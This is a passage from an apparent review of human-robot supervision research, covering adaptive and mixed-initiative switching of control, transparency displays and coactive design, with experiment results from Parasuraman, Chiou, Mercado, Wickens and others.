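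The simulation paused five times per mission so that participants could answer questions about the situation. On average, participants performed better and reported less workload as RoboLeader did more. But people with high spatial ability did worse at the highest level of automation, while people with low spatial ability continued to improve. With RoboLeader's help, people with low spatial ability also became nearly as aware of the situation as those with high spatial ability. More automation helped only the people who rated themselves as good at controlling their attention.

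With 30 participants, each of these groups was small, but if the differences are real, one fixed level of automation won't suit every operator. The experiment measured how well people found targets and answered questions about the situation, but not how well they took over after RoboLeader failed. It therefore shows the benefits of automation without testing its main drawback. Even at the highest level, the participant had the final say on routes, so the results don't apply to a system that changes the route without asking.

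### When the operator can't do the job by hand

Partial automation keeps operators ready for manual work, but this helps only if they can do the work manually. *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026) describes laboratory tests of a two-armed construction robot on three tasks, including drilling. Operators rarely succeeded with pure teleoperation because coordinating the two arms was too complex. With shared control, the operator identified the target and made the rough movements, while the robot handled the steps that needed precision. This was faster and more successful than pure teleoperation. Fully automatic operation did best, but only under conditions the researchers had set up in advance.

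If the automatic mode of a robot like this fails, an operator who takes over completely will probably fail too, however good their situation awareness is. Shared control, with the robot still doing the precise steps, would be a better fallback. Operators would then need to practice sharing the task, and practice in driving both arms alone would help little.

The operator and this robot each choose and carry out some of the actions, depending on which does that step better, which also differs from the division of work in the boundary hypothesis. For a robot that has to touch things, this may be a more practical way to keep a person involved than asking for a decision at every step and automating all the movement.

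### The cost of asking a person to decide

The time an operator spends on each robot limits how many robots one person can look after. Suppose each robot has to choose a route six times an hour, and an operator needs 20 seconds to look at the scene and decide. Each robot then takes up two minutes of the operator's time per hour, and 20 robots take up 40 minutes. With 43 vehicles per person, Waymo's ratio in February 2026, the choices would take 86 minutes an hour. These decision times are invented, but they illustrate why a company with a large fleet is unlikely to leave ordinary decisions to its staff.

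An overloaded operator might keep up by approving each suggestion without checking it, but would then process the information as passively as under full automation.

Partial control therefore suits a single robot that is hard to replace and does dangerous work, such as an arm that handles plutonium. Its operator is already there, and a few extra minutes per inspection matter little compared with a collision. Partial control suits a fleet of cheap delivery robots much less well, because companies that run them save money mainly by having each operator do less for each robot.

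A fixed rule for when to involve people can also overload them at the worst moment, as Waymo's rule about dark traffic signals did during the San Francisco blackout.

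## Shifting control between person and robot during the work

An operator may have too little to do one hour and too much the next, so any fixed division of work between person and robot will be wrong for part of the day. Adaptive automation changes the division during the work.

Suppose an engineer normally marks the cracks in pictures from a pipe-inspection robot, and software counts the pictures still waiting. When more than 50 are waiting, the software starts marking cracks itself. When fewer than 10 are left, it returns the task to the engineer. The designer has chosen what to monitor (the queue), when to switch (at 50), which task moves (marking cracks) and when it moves back (at 10). The two limits are set apart because if both were 50, a single picture could send the task back and forth.

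Software could also give some of the driving to an operator who has little to do, which would maintain the operator's awareness and skill. This addresses the out-of-the-loop problem more directly than taking work away from a busy operator, which prevents overload but may leave the operator knowing less about whatever the software has taken over.

Some evidence suggests that no single level of automation is best throughout a job. In *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (2021), 20 people playing a caregiver took a robot through a home-like space. They performed better on simple tasks when the robot navigated by itself, and on more complex tasks when they drove it with some assistance. Workload and situation awareness followed the same pattern. *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* (2025) proposes that the awareness an operator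 needs also changes during a mission. With a capable robot in easy surroundings, the operator can know very little and the team will still do well.

### What sets off a switch

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, list four kinds of trigger for shifting control. Designers can combine them.

| Trigger | Example | What can go wrong |
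|---|---|---|
| An event | A robot finds its path blocked | The designer must foresee the event, and the rule ignores how the operator is coping |
| Measured performance | The operator misses several alerts | The switch comes only after the operator has done badly |
| A physiological signal | The operator's heart rate climbs | The signal can change for reasons unrelated to the work |
| A model of the operator | The model predicts overload halfway through a mission | The model treats all operators alike |

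Event triggers are the simplest to build. *MOSAIC* (2026) describes a team of robots that work autonomously whenever possible. At some points of interest, a robot pauses its mission and waits for an operator to choose exactly where to take a measurement. The operator can also send the robot to a chosen position, start a prepared movement or drive it directly. The questions that Waymo's cars send to remote staff are also event triggers.

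The other triggers are meant to measure how well the operator is coping, usually by estimating workload. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* notes that researchers generally want to shift work between operator and machine when workload is "too high or too low", but that this is still hard to put into concrete terms. One way is to measure the operator's performance, but then the software needs a standard for what the operator should have done. That standard is easy to define for a missed alert but much harder for a poor decision.

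*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 35 experiments on adaptive automation. Triggers based on the operator's state gave the largest benefits, followed by those based on events. Triggers based on performance gave the smallest and least consistent benefits, and in some experiments they even increased workload, fatigue and anxiety, perhaps because people felt that the machine was correcting them. Overall, adaptive automation reduced workload by about half a standard deviation and improved performance by about a third of one. Because the meta-analysis included comparisons with manual work as well as with fixed automation, some of the benefit may come from having automation at all rather than from its ability to adapt.

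### Who may switch

In adaptive automation proper, the software switches control between the person and the robot. In adaptable automation, the operator does, for example by pressing a button to let the robot drive. In a mixed-initiative design, either can switch control, and each can overrule the other.

Software can switch control when the operator is too busy to notice that a change is needed. An operator who does the switching always knows when it happened, and may understand the situation better than the software. Johnson cites experiments in which people under high stress worked more actively and felt more confident when they controlled the switching themselves. A mixed-initiative design is supposed to combine these advantages, but it also means the operator and the software can disagree.

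### A drone, a ground vehicle and a radio

Parasuraman and colleagues tested a performance trigger on 16 young adults, who supervised a simulated drone and a simulated ground vehicle in five-minute missions. Each participant had four jobs at once:

- identifying 20 targets that the drone found, each within six seconds
- responding when the ground vehicle stopped, which happened seven times, and sending it onward or around an obstacle
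- answering the radio, which carried call signs and questions about the situation
- pressing the space bar whenever an icon moved on the map, which happened eight times

Halfway through an adaptive mission, after four icons on the map had moved, the software checked how many of the moves the participant had noticed. If the participant had noticed fewer than half, the software took over identifying the drone's targets. In static missions, it took over at the halfway point whatever the participant's score, and in manual missions it never did. Each participant did four missions of each kind, two with an easy radio task and two with a hard one.

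The detection and awareness results below come from the second half of the missions. The workload ratings cover whole missions.

| | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon moves noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of automation helped a great deal compared with manual work. Adaptive automation also did better than static automation on icon moves (by about a third) and on workload. The difference in awareness could have been due to chance, and the second half of each mission had only two awareness questions.

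Giving people help only when they need it can't explain much of adaptive automation's advantage over static automation, although that is the explanation Parasuraman and colleagues give. The software took over in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, including all 32 with the hard radio task, so in nearly every case participants got the same help at the same moment as in a static mission. The results also stayed the same when the researchers left out the people who had not needed help. The difference may have come from something else about the adaptive missions, or from chance.

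The experiment did not test how people recover from an automation failure. The researchers never made the target recognition fail, and once it was on, it stayed on until the mission ended, so no participant had to take the task back. The results therefore concern overload and provide little evidence about being out of the loop. The task most like rescuing a robot was dealing with the ground vehicle's stops, and neither kind of automation made people faster at it.

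A preliminary experiment without automation is more directly relevant to rescue. Its 16 participants noticed 35 percent of icon moves while they were busy with the drone, but only 13 percent when the icon moved just as the ground vehicle stopped and its status bar flashed. An alert from one robot can thus keep an operator from noticing what is happening to the others, which is a reason to be careful about when a system hands control of a robot to its operator.

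### Switching when the robot stops making progress

In *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021) monitored the robot's progress rather than monitoring the operator. Their robot could drive itself or follow the operator's joypad, and in the mixed-initiative version both the operator and the software could switch between these modes.

A route planner with an idealised map, free of unexpected obstacles, calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal. The difference between that speed and the robot's actual speed is the error. To keep brief hesitations from causing a switch, the software uses a running average:

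*E*ₜ = 0.06*e*ₜ + 0.94*E*ₜ₋₁

Here *e*ₜ is the latest error and *E*ₜ is the new average. The software switches when the average exceeds about 0.07 metres per second. If the robot suddenly got stuck and the error stayed at its maximum of 0.1, the average would take about 20 updates to reach 0.07. The researchers chose 0.06 and 0.07 because they best reproduced when people had switched in an earlier experiment. They also added an exception for when the robot is reversing, since whoever is driving is probably trying to get it out of a corner.

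The error shows that the robot isn't getting closer to its goal, but not why. The software simply switches control between the person and the robot, on the assumption that the one who wasn't driving will do better.

The researchers first tested the system in simulation with 16 people, who drove a robot through a small maze and back. On each leg, sensor noise disturbed the robot's own navigation in one area, and in another the operator had to compare pictures of rotated objects. In the second experiment, twelve people used a real robot to search three areas of a university building for hazard signs and "victims". A toy meerkat represented a living person and a teddy bear a dead one. An unmapped box narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser sensor, and one office had weak Wi-Fi.

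| Experiment | Who could switch | Time in seconds | Workload (NASA-TLX) | Switches per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Operator only | 419 | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| Simulation | Software only | 392 | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| Simulation | Either | 374 | 33.2 | 13.6, of which 1.3 by software |
| Real robot | Nobody (manual driving) | 366 | 38.9 | None |
| Real robot | Operator only | 328 | 25.9 | 9.1 |
| Real robot | Either | 350 | 29.9 | 15.1, of which 3.4 by software |

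In simulation, the mixed-initiative version was the fastest. However, the operator-only results came from the same people in the same maze seven months earlier, so the participants may have improved with practice. Comparing the mixed and software-only versions is fairer, because participants used both in the same experiment, in varied order. Letting the operator switch control, as well as the software, saved 18 seconds but made the work feel somewhat harder.

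The software made only about one switch per mixed run, yet its presence seems to have changed how people worked. Most said they trusted it to take over if necessary. One said that even a completely neglected robot would "at least" do "something meaningful". This confidence may have helped them concentrate on the pictures, but it also resembles the complacency that Kaber and Endsley described. The experiment did not include a case where the software failed to step in.

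The advantage disappeared with the real robot. Operators who did their own switching were clearly faster than those who drove manually throughout. Times for the mixed-initiative version fell in between and did not differ significantly from either.

Chiou and colleagues attribute this mainly to a conflict for control. An operator might drive closer to a hazard sign to read it. The software, whose goal was still the centre of the room, would detect a lack of progress and switch to autonomous driving, and the operator would then switch back to finish looking. The same thing happened when people struggled to get past the box in the doorway. Participants said the software was sometimes useful but also intrusive, and that it kept them from driving freely.

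The number of switches fits this account. Operators made 11.7 switches per mixed run, not counting the software's 3.4, compared with 9.1 when only they could switch. Many of the extra switches were probably attempts to take control back. Runs with more switches by the software also took longer. The conflict may have slowed people down, but the software would also step in more often for operators who were already slow.

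### Can operators judge when to switch?

There is reason for caution about leaving the choice to the operator, though the real-robot results might support it. In *Influence of situation awareness on control allocation for remote robots* (2013), Desai, Medvedev and colleagues ran two sets of experiments that varied how well operators could follow a remote robot's situation and how reliable its automation was. Operators with poor awareness used the autonomous modes more, and they performed worse even when the automation was reliable.

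According to a later report on the same project to the US National Science Foundation, reproduced by the research-grant database Grantome, reducing operators' awareness increased their trust in the robot. This is worrying because the operators who know least about a robot may be the most willing to leave it alone, which gives them even less reason to find out what it is doing.

These findings do not show that the operators chose badly. Someone who can't see the surroundings clearly may be right to let a reliable robot drive. The poorer performance could have come from the lack of awareness itself, and those operators might have done even worse driving by hand. Testing their judgement would require comparing the mode they chose with the other mode in the same conditions. Desai and colleagues concluded that designers should give operators a better view of the situation rather than have software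 choose the mode for them.

Operators also seem to switch partly out of habit. In Chiou and colleagues' simulation, people who had switched often in the first experiment also switched often in the mixed-initiative runs seven months later (r = .85). Switching more often was not associated with better performance. The researchers suggest that personality or a preference for being in control may affect how often people switch, along with the needs of the task.

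*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025) compares switches initiated by the robot with switches initiated by the operator. Participants either drove a robot through a simulated office or monitored it while it drove itself, and did another task at the same time. When the robot initiated the switches, the work was more efficient and participants reported a lower workload, but they had less situation awareness than when they initiated the switches themselves. The study measured awareness by what participants felt they knew, which is a weaker measure than SAGAT's questions. Still, the result suggests that deciding when to switch helps keep operators in the loop, because they can't decide sensibly without looking at what the robot is doing.

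Software that is good at switching control between person and robot may remove one of the operator's last reasons to pay attention. That may be worthwhile for a robot that rarely needs help. But if the operator has to deal with failures the software does not recognise, the lost awareness matters more than the time saved.

### Surprises, extra work and oscillation

At every switch, the operator's belief about who is in control may not match the software's setting. Johnson warns that an operator who does not expect a switch may fail to take over, assuming the automation is handling the problem. In one experiment in the meta-analysis, the automation changed modes so often and with so little explanation that people wondered if it was malfunctioning. USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, warns in a literature review that badly managed transitions in an aircraft can be catastrophic.

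Designers usually try to reduce surprise by announcing the change of control. Chiou and colleagues' software sounded an alarm like an aircraft's engine-failure warning, named the new mode aloud and showed it on the screen. These signals indicate that control has shifted, but displays that show why might do more to prevent the conflicts the researchers saw. Johnson also recommends that operators be able to override a change of control quickly.

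A switch can also create work when the operator has least time for it. Even when the software takes over to help, the operator must read the message, check what the software is now doing and perhaps reverse the takeover. Designers can make switches rarer by requiring two signs of trouble at once, such as a drop in performance and a high workload. The software can also offer help and wait for the operator to accept. This avoids unwanted takeovers, but it gives an overloaded operator another question to answer, and a distracted operator may not answer it.

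To prevent oscillation, a designer can require a minimum time between switches. Chiou and colleagues' software restarted its running average after each switch and could not switch again for a couple of seconds. The conflict happened anyway, because operators needed longer than that to read a sign or get through a doorway. A longer pause would give them more time, but it would apply whatever the operator was doing, so it would also delay help for one who really had neglected the robot.

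Chiou and colleagues therefore want the software to work out what the operator is trying to do. If it recognised that the operator was heading for the sign, it would stop treating the detour as a lack of progress. *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction* (2025) applies this idea to a robot that predicts where its operator wants to go and replans its path to match. The researchers tested it with people driving a real robot in a search-and-rescue task. Chiou and colleagues also propose letting the operator and the software negotiate, so that an operator in the middle of a manoeuvre could refuse to hand over control, and the software could insist in an emergency.

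A more radical approach, shared control, avoids switches altogether by continuously combining the operator's commands with the robot's own. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared shared control with a takeover button on a simulated telepresence robot, which lets a person see and move around a distant place. The two methods had similar outcomes. Shared control also needs someone at the controls, so it can't help much when the operator is busy elsewhere.

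*SAPS* (2026) reports more encouraging results for trading control, from tests in which people worked with a robot running a pretrained control policy. On real hardware, with 13 participants, the robot alone succeeded in 8 percent of attempts, and people driving it manually succeeded in 35 percent. When people could take over from the policy, success rose to 77 percent, although they were in control only 44 percent of the time. Blending the person's commands with the policy's gave 64 percent. In simulation, taking over gave 66 percent, and blending gave 44 percent, no better than manual driving.

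Here the person and the robot clearly made up for each other's weaknesses. But a robot that fails more than nine times out of ten gives its operator no chance to stop paying attention. The operators were ready to take over because they had to do it constantly, and the same method might work much less well with a robot that needed help once a week.

### Handing work back to keep the operator ready

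With a very reliable robot, a designer could instead give the operator some of the work at regular intervals. Johnson reports that people detected critical changes better when adaptive systems periodically put them back in the loop than under constant high automation. The average benefit across measures of safety, awareness and failure recovery was about 0.3 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.55. The effect is modest and uncertain, but this evidence addresses the out-of-the-loop problem more directly than most of the evidence on adaptive automation.

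It is unknown whether adaptive automation also preserves skill over months or years, because none of the 35 experiments measured long-term retention. In two of them, people did the task manually afterwards. Manual performance did not differ between adaptive and static automation in one, and appeared to decline slightly after adaptive automation in the other.

Handing work back is also harder with several robots. Wong and Seet (2017), in *Workload, awareness and automation in multiple-robot supervision*, recommend letting the level of automation vary separately for each of the four stages of the work. They leave open how this flexibility would affect the operator's workload. Even with two levels per stage, a robot could be in any of 16 configurations, and the operator would have to know which one before stepping in.

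An operator with 20 delivery robots could drive one of them for a few minutes every hour, but would learn nothing from this about what the other 19 were doing. If all 20 were equally likely to fail next, there would be only a 1 in 20 chance that the operator had recently driven the one that failed.

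## Showing operators what the robot is doing and why

Sharing the work between person and robot takes up the operator's time, whether the division is fixed or adaptive. A transparent interface leaves the work to the robot and shows the operator what the robot is doing, why, what it predicts will happen and how confident it is. If a good display could keep operators ready to help, companies would not have to make their robots less autonomous.

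The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* that people are put out of the loop by automation that corrects for trouble without giving any clear sign of it, not by automation itself.

In one of Norman's cases, an airliner was cruising when the second officer noticed fuel dropping in tank 3, although all three engines were supposed to be drawing from tank 2. The captain sent the second officer to look at the wing through a cabin window and then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft started to roll. It was losing fuel from one wing, and the autopilot had been correcting for an imbalance of about 2,000 pounds.

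Norman compared an autopilot with a first officer who flies by hand. To the captain, the flying is automated either way. But a first officer who had to keep turning the wheel further would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more".

In another case, which involved no automation, a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod in 1979. The captain, who was flying, had become incapacitated and may already have been dead. The first officer said the approach was too low and got no answer, but this captain hardly ever answered. Norman concluded that a lack of feedback is enough to put someone out of the loop. The case also shows that a human colleague can give as little feedback as an autopilot. When United Airlines had captains feign subtle incapacitation in a simulator, a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

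Making information available doesn't ensure that operators notice it. During the fuel leak, all three crew members could have seen the turned wheel. In an informal simulator rerun that Norman took part in, the second officer missed it again despite having read the report of the original incident. Adding more alarms would not have helped either, because alarms with fixed thresholds already produced too many unreliable warnings. Norman wanted feedback more like cockpit conversation, in which people mention something odd before they know what it means.

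In 1989, any competent programmer could have written a warning for a wheel that keeps turning, but the next fault would involve some other part, and nobody knew how to build software that could detect such problems in general. Such software is now more feasible. The AI supervisor in RoboHarness-Zero checks a robot's progress against its own plan every eight seconds, and similar software could alert an operator that a robot has missed the same grasp twice.

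### Three levels of information

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, sets out what a display should contain. Its model has three levels, based on Endsley's levels of situation awareness. Level 1 covers the robot's current state, goal and proposed action. Level 2 covers the robot's reasons and the constraints it has taken into account. Level 3 covers the expected outcome, the chance of success and any uncertainty.

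The hospital robot from the opening example had stopped at an angle in front of a half-open door, with one drawer unlocked. An invented display for it might look like this:

| Level | What the display shows | What the technician learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stopped 4 minutes ago while backing out of the room. Next stop: pharmacy. Drawer 2 unlocked. | The robot was leaving, not entering |
| 2 | Backed out to make way for a bed. Stopped because the door is touching its left side. | The door is the obstacle |
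| 3 | "Resume" will continue the move backwards. Chance of clearing the door: 60 percent. Rear camera blocked: the bed may still be there. | Someone should check the corridor before pressing "resume" |

Endsley's levels build on one another, but an operator may not need all three levels of the display. Chen and colleagues suggest that someone in a hurry could manage with levels 1 and 3. Likewise, the technician can do without knowing why the robot reversed, but needs to know what "resume" will do.

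The model is meant to match people's trust to a robot's reliability, so a display that reveals the robot's weaknesses should lower their trust. Chen and colleagues want operators to accept more of the software's correct suggestions and reject more of its wrong ones. A display that leads operators to accept more suggestions of both kinds may do harm.

### Watching a robotic squad member

Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, tested the model with a simulated robot vehicle that accompanies soldiers on foot. Forty-five college students watched its icon move across a map and answered questions about it. Each student used one of three displays, with 15 students per display:

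- The status display had four icons for the vehicle's perception, battery, mechanical condition and communications, each coloured green, yellow or red.
- The second display added zones for shelling, communications and terrain, in red for hazards and green for advantages.
- The third display also showed how certain each zone was and what condition the vehicle would be in at the end of the route.

The students went through six scenarios and answered each of eight questions three times per scenario.

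| | Status | Status and zones | Status, zones and forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on four questions that any of the displays could answer | 78.2% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| "Why were the resources reduced?" | 30.8% | 85.5% | 79.2% |
| Trust before and after, from 11 to 77 | 54.6, 52.7 | 57.2, 60.7 | 61.5, 60.1 |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 38.1 | 37.2 | 41.4 |

A combined test of the four shared questions found a difference between the displays (p = .014), which Boyce and colleagues count as partial support for transparency. But the averages are almost identical, and no single question showed a reliable difference. The status display did not show the causes, so the large gap on the question about them shows that students could read the added information, but not that they understood the rest of the situation any better.

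The change from before to after on the trust scale in the table depended on the display (p = .045), but no two displays differed reliably, and a second scale did not show the same effect. Workload did not differ reliably either. Of the 15 students with the fullest display, 12 named the current status icons when asked which parts they had found useful, and none of the 15 named the forecast.

The students made no decisions for the robot, so the experiment did not measure correct use or response time. Boyce and colleagues say it is better treated as a pilot study. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes a later squad-member experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, who paused the simulation to ask questions, as in SAGAT. Adding predicted outcomes improved understanding and prediction, but also adding uncertainty did not improve them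 further.

### Accepting and rejecting a planner's advice

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which participants directed several uncrewed vehicles. For every mission, the software recommended a Plan A and offered a Plan B, and participants had to choose between them. Plan A was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or what the commander wanted.

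Each participant did eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed only the basic plans. The second added the reasons for the recommendation, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage. The third also showed what was uncertain, for example how fog would affect speed.

Bhaskara reports how often participants used the recommendation correctly. The figures for the basic display and the number of correct choices are calculated from those results.

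| | Plans only | With reasons | With reasons and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted Plan A when it was right | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Rejected Plan A when it was wrong | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Correct choices in eight missions | 5.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |

Participants with the basic display did little better than someone who always chose Plan A, who would have been right five times out of eight. Showing the reasons helped participants both accept good plans and reject bad ones, while showing the uncertainty helped mainly with rejecting bad ones. Neither response time nor workload increased. Participants trusted the software's recommendations more with the fullest display than with the basic one, although the recommendations were no more reliable.

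This strongly supports transparency, but the conditions were favourable. Participants received messages during the task, including intelligence reports, and could catch the software's mistakes by comparing its reasons with those messages. An operator called to a stalled robot may have no source of information except the robot.

### Wickens's "free lunch"

In a talk for NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) asked whether transparency could be a "free lunch" that avoids the trade-off between good routine performance and good recovery. If operators recover badly because they don't know what the automation is doing, a better display should help them without reducing the benefits of automation.

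Wickens described tests in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used software that recommended manoeuvres to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of correct advice, one recommendation would have sent an aircraft into the path of another. Half the participants had an extra display that showed aircraft altitudes in profile, which an ordinary radar screen doesn't.

In this task, transparency seemed to help without a trade-off. The extra display improved routine performance a little and greatly reduced the harm from the first failure. Participants who had it also answered more questions about the situation correctly.

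However, the display showed the traffic, not the reasons for the software's advice. Wickens counts such raw data as transparency, but it might have helped controllers just as much without automated advice. The tests also did not include a failure of less advanced automation, a comparison needed to show that transparency removes the extra loss of performance when more advanced automation fails. Wickens acknowledged that "the full experiment remains to be done".

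Reviews of other experiments are fairly favourable. Bhaskara compared five studies and found that giving the software's reasons generally improved performance, while further detail had inconsistent effects. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments. It reported that transparency had promising effects on awareness and performance, without added workload, when people judged proposals or supervised automation, but that results were weaker when people only watched.

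According to *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), a later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. The meta-analysis covered both normal operation and automation failures. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports that people with a more transparent display used advice more accurately, made correct decisions faster and had a lower workload.

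In 12 of the 17 experiments reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues, the participants had no expertise in the task. In a later study, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship navigators interpret information from a system that avoids collisions and groundings. According to van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency affected the navigators' awareness and task performance but not their workload.

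### Wrong advice and sudden loss

In most of these tests of failure, the software gave wrong advice but kept running, so the person could check its recommendation against the information on the screen. If the software suddenly stops doing its job, the person has to take over, and the software's explanations may be out of date or disappear.

Even for wrong advice, the results are less consistent than Mercado and colleagues' experiment suggests. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), people accepted 94 percent of correct advice with a highly transparent display and 88 percent with a moderately transparent one, but they were no better at rejecting wrong advice with the highly transparent display.

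Pharmer and colleagues had 72 students steer a simulated ship to avoid collisions. Software recommended turning left or right, and was correct on 28 of the 32 occasions that required a turn. In an earlier experiment, people had followed only 71 percent of such advice, although 87 percent of it was right. They were especially likely to reject advice to turn left, because they had learned a rule to pass behind the other ship. For the new experiment, the researchers made the software take the collision rules into account and told participants it did. People then followed the advice more often and steered more safely. But the software and the explanation had both changed, so the experiment doesn't show how much the explanation alone contributed.

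The closest test of sudden loss comes from nuclear power. Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments in a full plant simulator for *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019). Van de Merwe and colleagues report that licensed operators responded faster to disturbances and found the work less demanding when displays showed what the automation was doing to individual components.

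In the third experiment, one automated system started up the whole plant, and the operators had to step in if it was interrupted. Separate displays showed the system's past and current actions, but did not clearly help the operators respond to disturbances. The operators also detected fewer deviations and did fewer checks of their own. Perhaps the extra displays drew their attention away from the plant. If so, an explanation placed on the camera picture or map might help a robot's operator more than a separate page of text.

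Results with uncrewed aircraft are more encouraging. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe experiments in which participants monitored an aircraft and steered it around hazards by hand. Messages about what the aircraft could and couldn't do improved participants' awareness and lowered their workload. One such message read "Please control my altitude and speed, I can follow my flight path". A stalled robot could report that its arm still works but it can't find a route. The operator would then know which part of the job to take over without first working out why the robot stalled.

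A display could also prepare people before anything fails. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023) proposes that transparency may help people learn a task that automation is doing for them and improve their awareness when the automation unexpectedly fails. What they had learned would still be useful if the display went blank. Researchers could test this by letting people work with a transparent system for several sessions and then removing the software and its display together, but none of the experiments described here did so.

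### Attention, reading time and misplaced trust

A display helps only operators who look at it, and the hospital technician has no reason to open the robot's status page on an ordinary morning. Better feedback also doesn't prevent complacency, which Norman later expected among people supervising automated cars.

Conversational remarks could reach operators who aren't looking, but a large fleet would make too many of them. If each of 20 robots made one remark every ten minutes, their operator would hear one every 30 seconds on average. For a fleet that size, it makes more sense to save the explanation until a robot needs help and the operator has to look anyway. The display must then bring an operator who hasn't been watching up to date, which is harder than keeping an attentive one informed.

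More detail also takes longer to read. Only two of the experiments reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues found that it increased workload, although Chen and colleagues had expected an increase. In one, people looked at the display for longer, and in the other the researchers attributed the increase to the additional text. Some experiments found slower responses. Designers can limit the added time and effort by letting software calculate the likely outcomes and by combining the information in a single graphic.

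Explanations can also make people trust a robot that is wrong. In a convoy experiment that Bhaskara describes, software sometimes recommended changing route. Participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations when the software gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area, but that improvement disappeared when it also gave the time of the report. The time may be useful, but participants apparently found it hard to interpret. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias*, similarly found that performance fell and automation bias, the tendency to follow software uncritically, rose as the display gave more of the reasoning.

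Higher trust is not in itself evidence of harm. Pharmer and colleagues found only a weak relation between how much people said they trusted the software and how often they followed its advice. Whether people accept wrong advice matters more, and the evidence on that is mixed. Extra information helped Mercado and colleagues' participants reject wrong advice, made no difference in the 2023 experiment, and led people to accept it more often in the convoy study.

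One approach is to show operators how uncertain the software is. Mercado and colleagues found that this helped, but Pharmer and colleagues found no benefit from confidence estimates, and there was none in the 2024 experiment, where the software was described as either "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The results may differ because a specific warning, such as that fog could slow a vehicle, tells the operator what to check, while a label like "somewhat confident" does not.

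### Reasons that may not be the real ones

In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the information supporting each recommendation was always accurate. Designers can't guarantee the same accuracy for a robot with a learned control policy, which may turn camera images into movements without recording any reason. Another program then has to generate the explanation, and it may give a plausible reason that had no influence on the robot's movement.

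Even level 1 of the display can be wrong. In one of the RoboHarness-Zero kitchen tests, a robot instructed to fetch a peeler brought a knife. A display that took its text from the instruction would have shown "fetching peeler" the whole time.

Designers can reduce this risk by showing things they can measure, such as the camera picture, the latest commands and the distance the robot has moved in the past minute. The altitude display in Wickens's tests showed this kind of information and helped controllers deal with wrong advice, even though it didn't explain how the software had produced that advice. Similarly, an operator who sees a knife in the gripper can tell that something is wrong without an explanation of the policy's behavior.

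Measurements alone may not show what the robot will do next, so operators may still want an explanation. Developers can test explanations by changing the supposed cause. If the display lists a half-open door as the reason the robot stopped, they can rerun the scene in simulation with the door fully open. If the robot still stops, the door was probably not the reason, or at least not the only one. Even explanations that pass many such tests could be wrong when the robot stops somewhere new.

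## Giving person and robot work that depends on each other

Operators would have a reason to look at a robot's display if they needed something from the robot to do their own work. Even a good display doesn't give them that reason by itself. On this view, operators' awareness depends on how designers connect the person's work to the robot's, as well as on how much of the work they automate.

*The fundamental principle of coactive design* (2011) sets out an approach to designing human-robot teams in which the person's work and the robot's depend on each other. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues worry that as a robot becomes more autonomous, it burdens its operator less but becomes opaque, so the operator can no longer follow what it is doing or predict what it will do next.

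In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2010) say that "autonomy" usually covers two properties. Self-sufficiency is how much a robot can do without help, and self-directedness is how free it is from outside control. They add support for interdependence, the ability to give and accept help, which a designer can change separately from the other two. A hospital robot might cross the building alone and choose its own route, yet be unable to report that it is running late or accept a warning that the east lift is broken. Giving it both abilities would not make it any less autonomous.

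Levels of automation don't describe how the person and robot depend on each other. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) examines a level at which the computer chooses an action and the person can approve it, and lists what each needs from the other. The person needs the computer's reasoning and confidence to approve sensibly, and the computer needs the approval and any limits on what it may do. Two robots at the same level could differ completely in how well they meet these needs.

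### A perfect partner that people could not follow

The group tested the first half of the argument, that autonomy brings opacity, in a simulated building with nine rooms. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, describe how 24 students each worked with a software agent to deliver coloured blocks in a set order. The two partners could not see each other, and each could see only the blocks in its own room. Every student worked with four versions of the agent:

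1. The agent took one step per command, such as entering a room or picking up a block.
2. It combined a few steps, such as going to a room and entering it.
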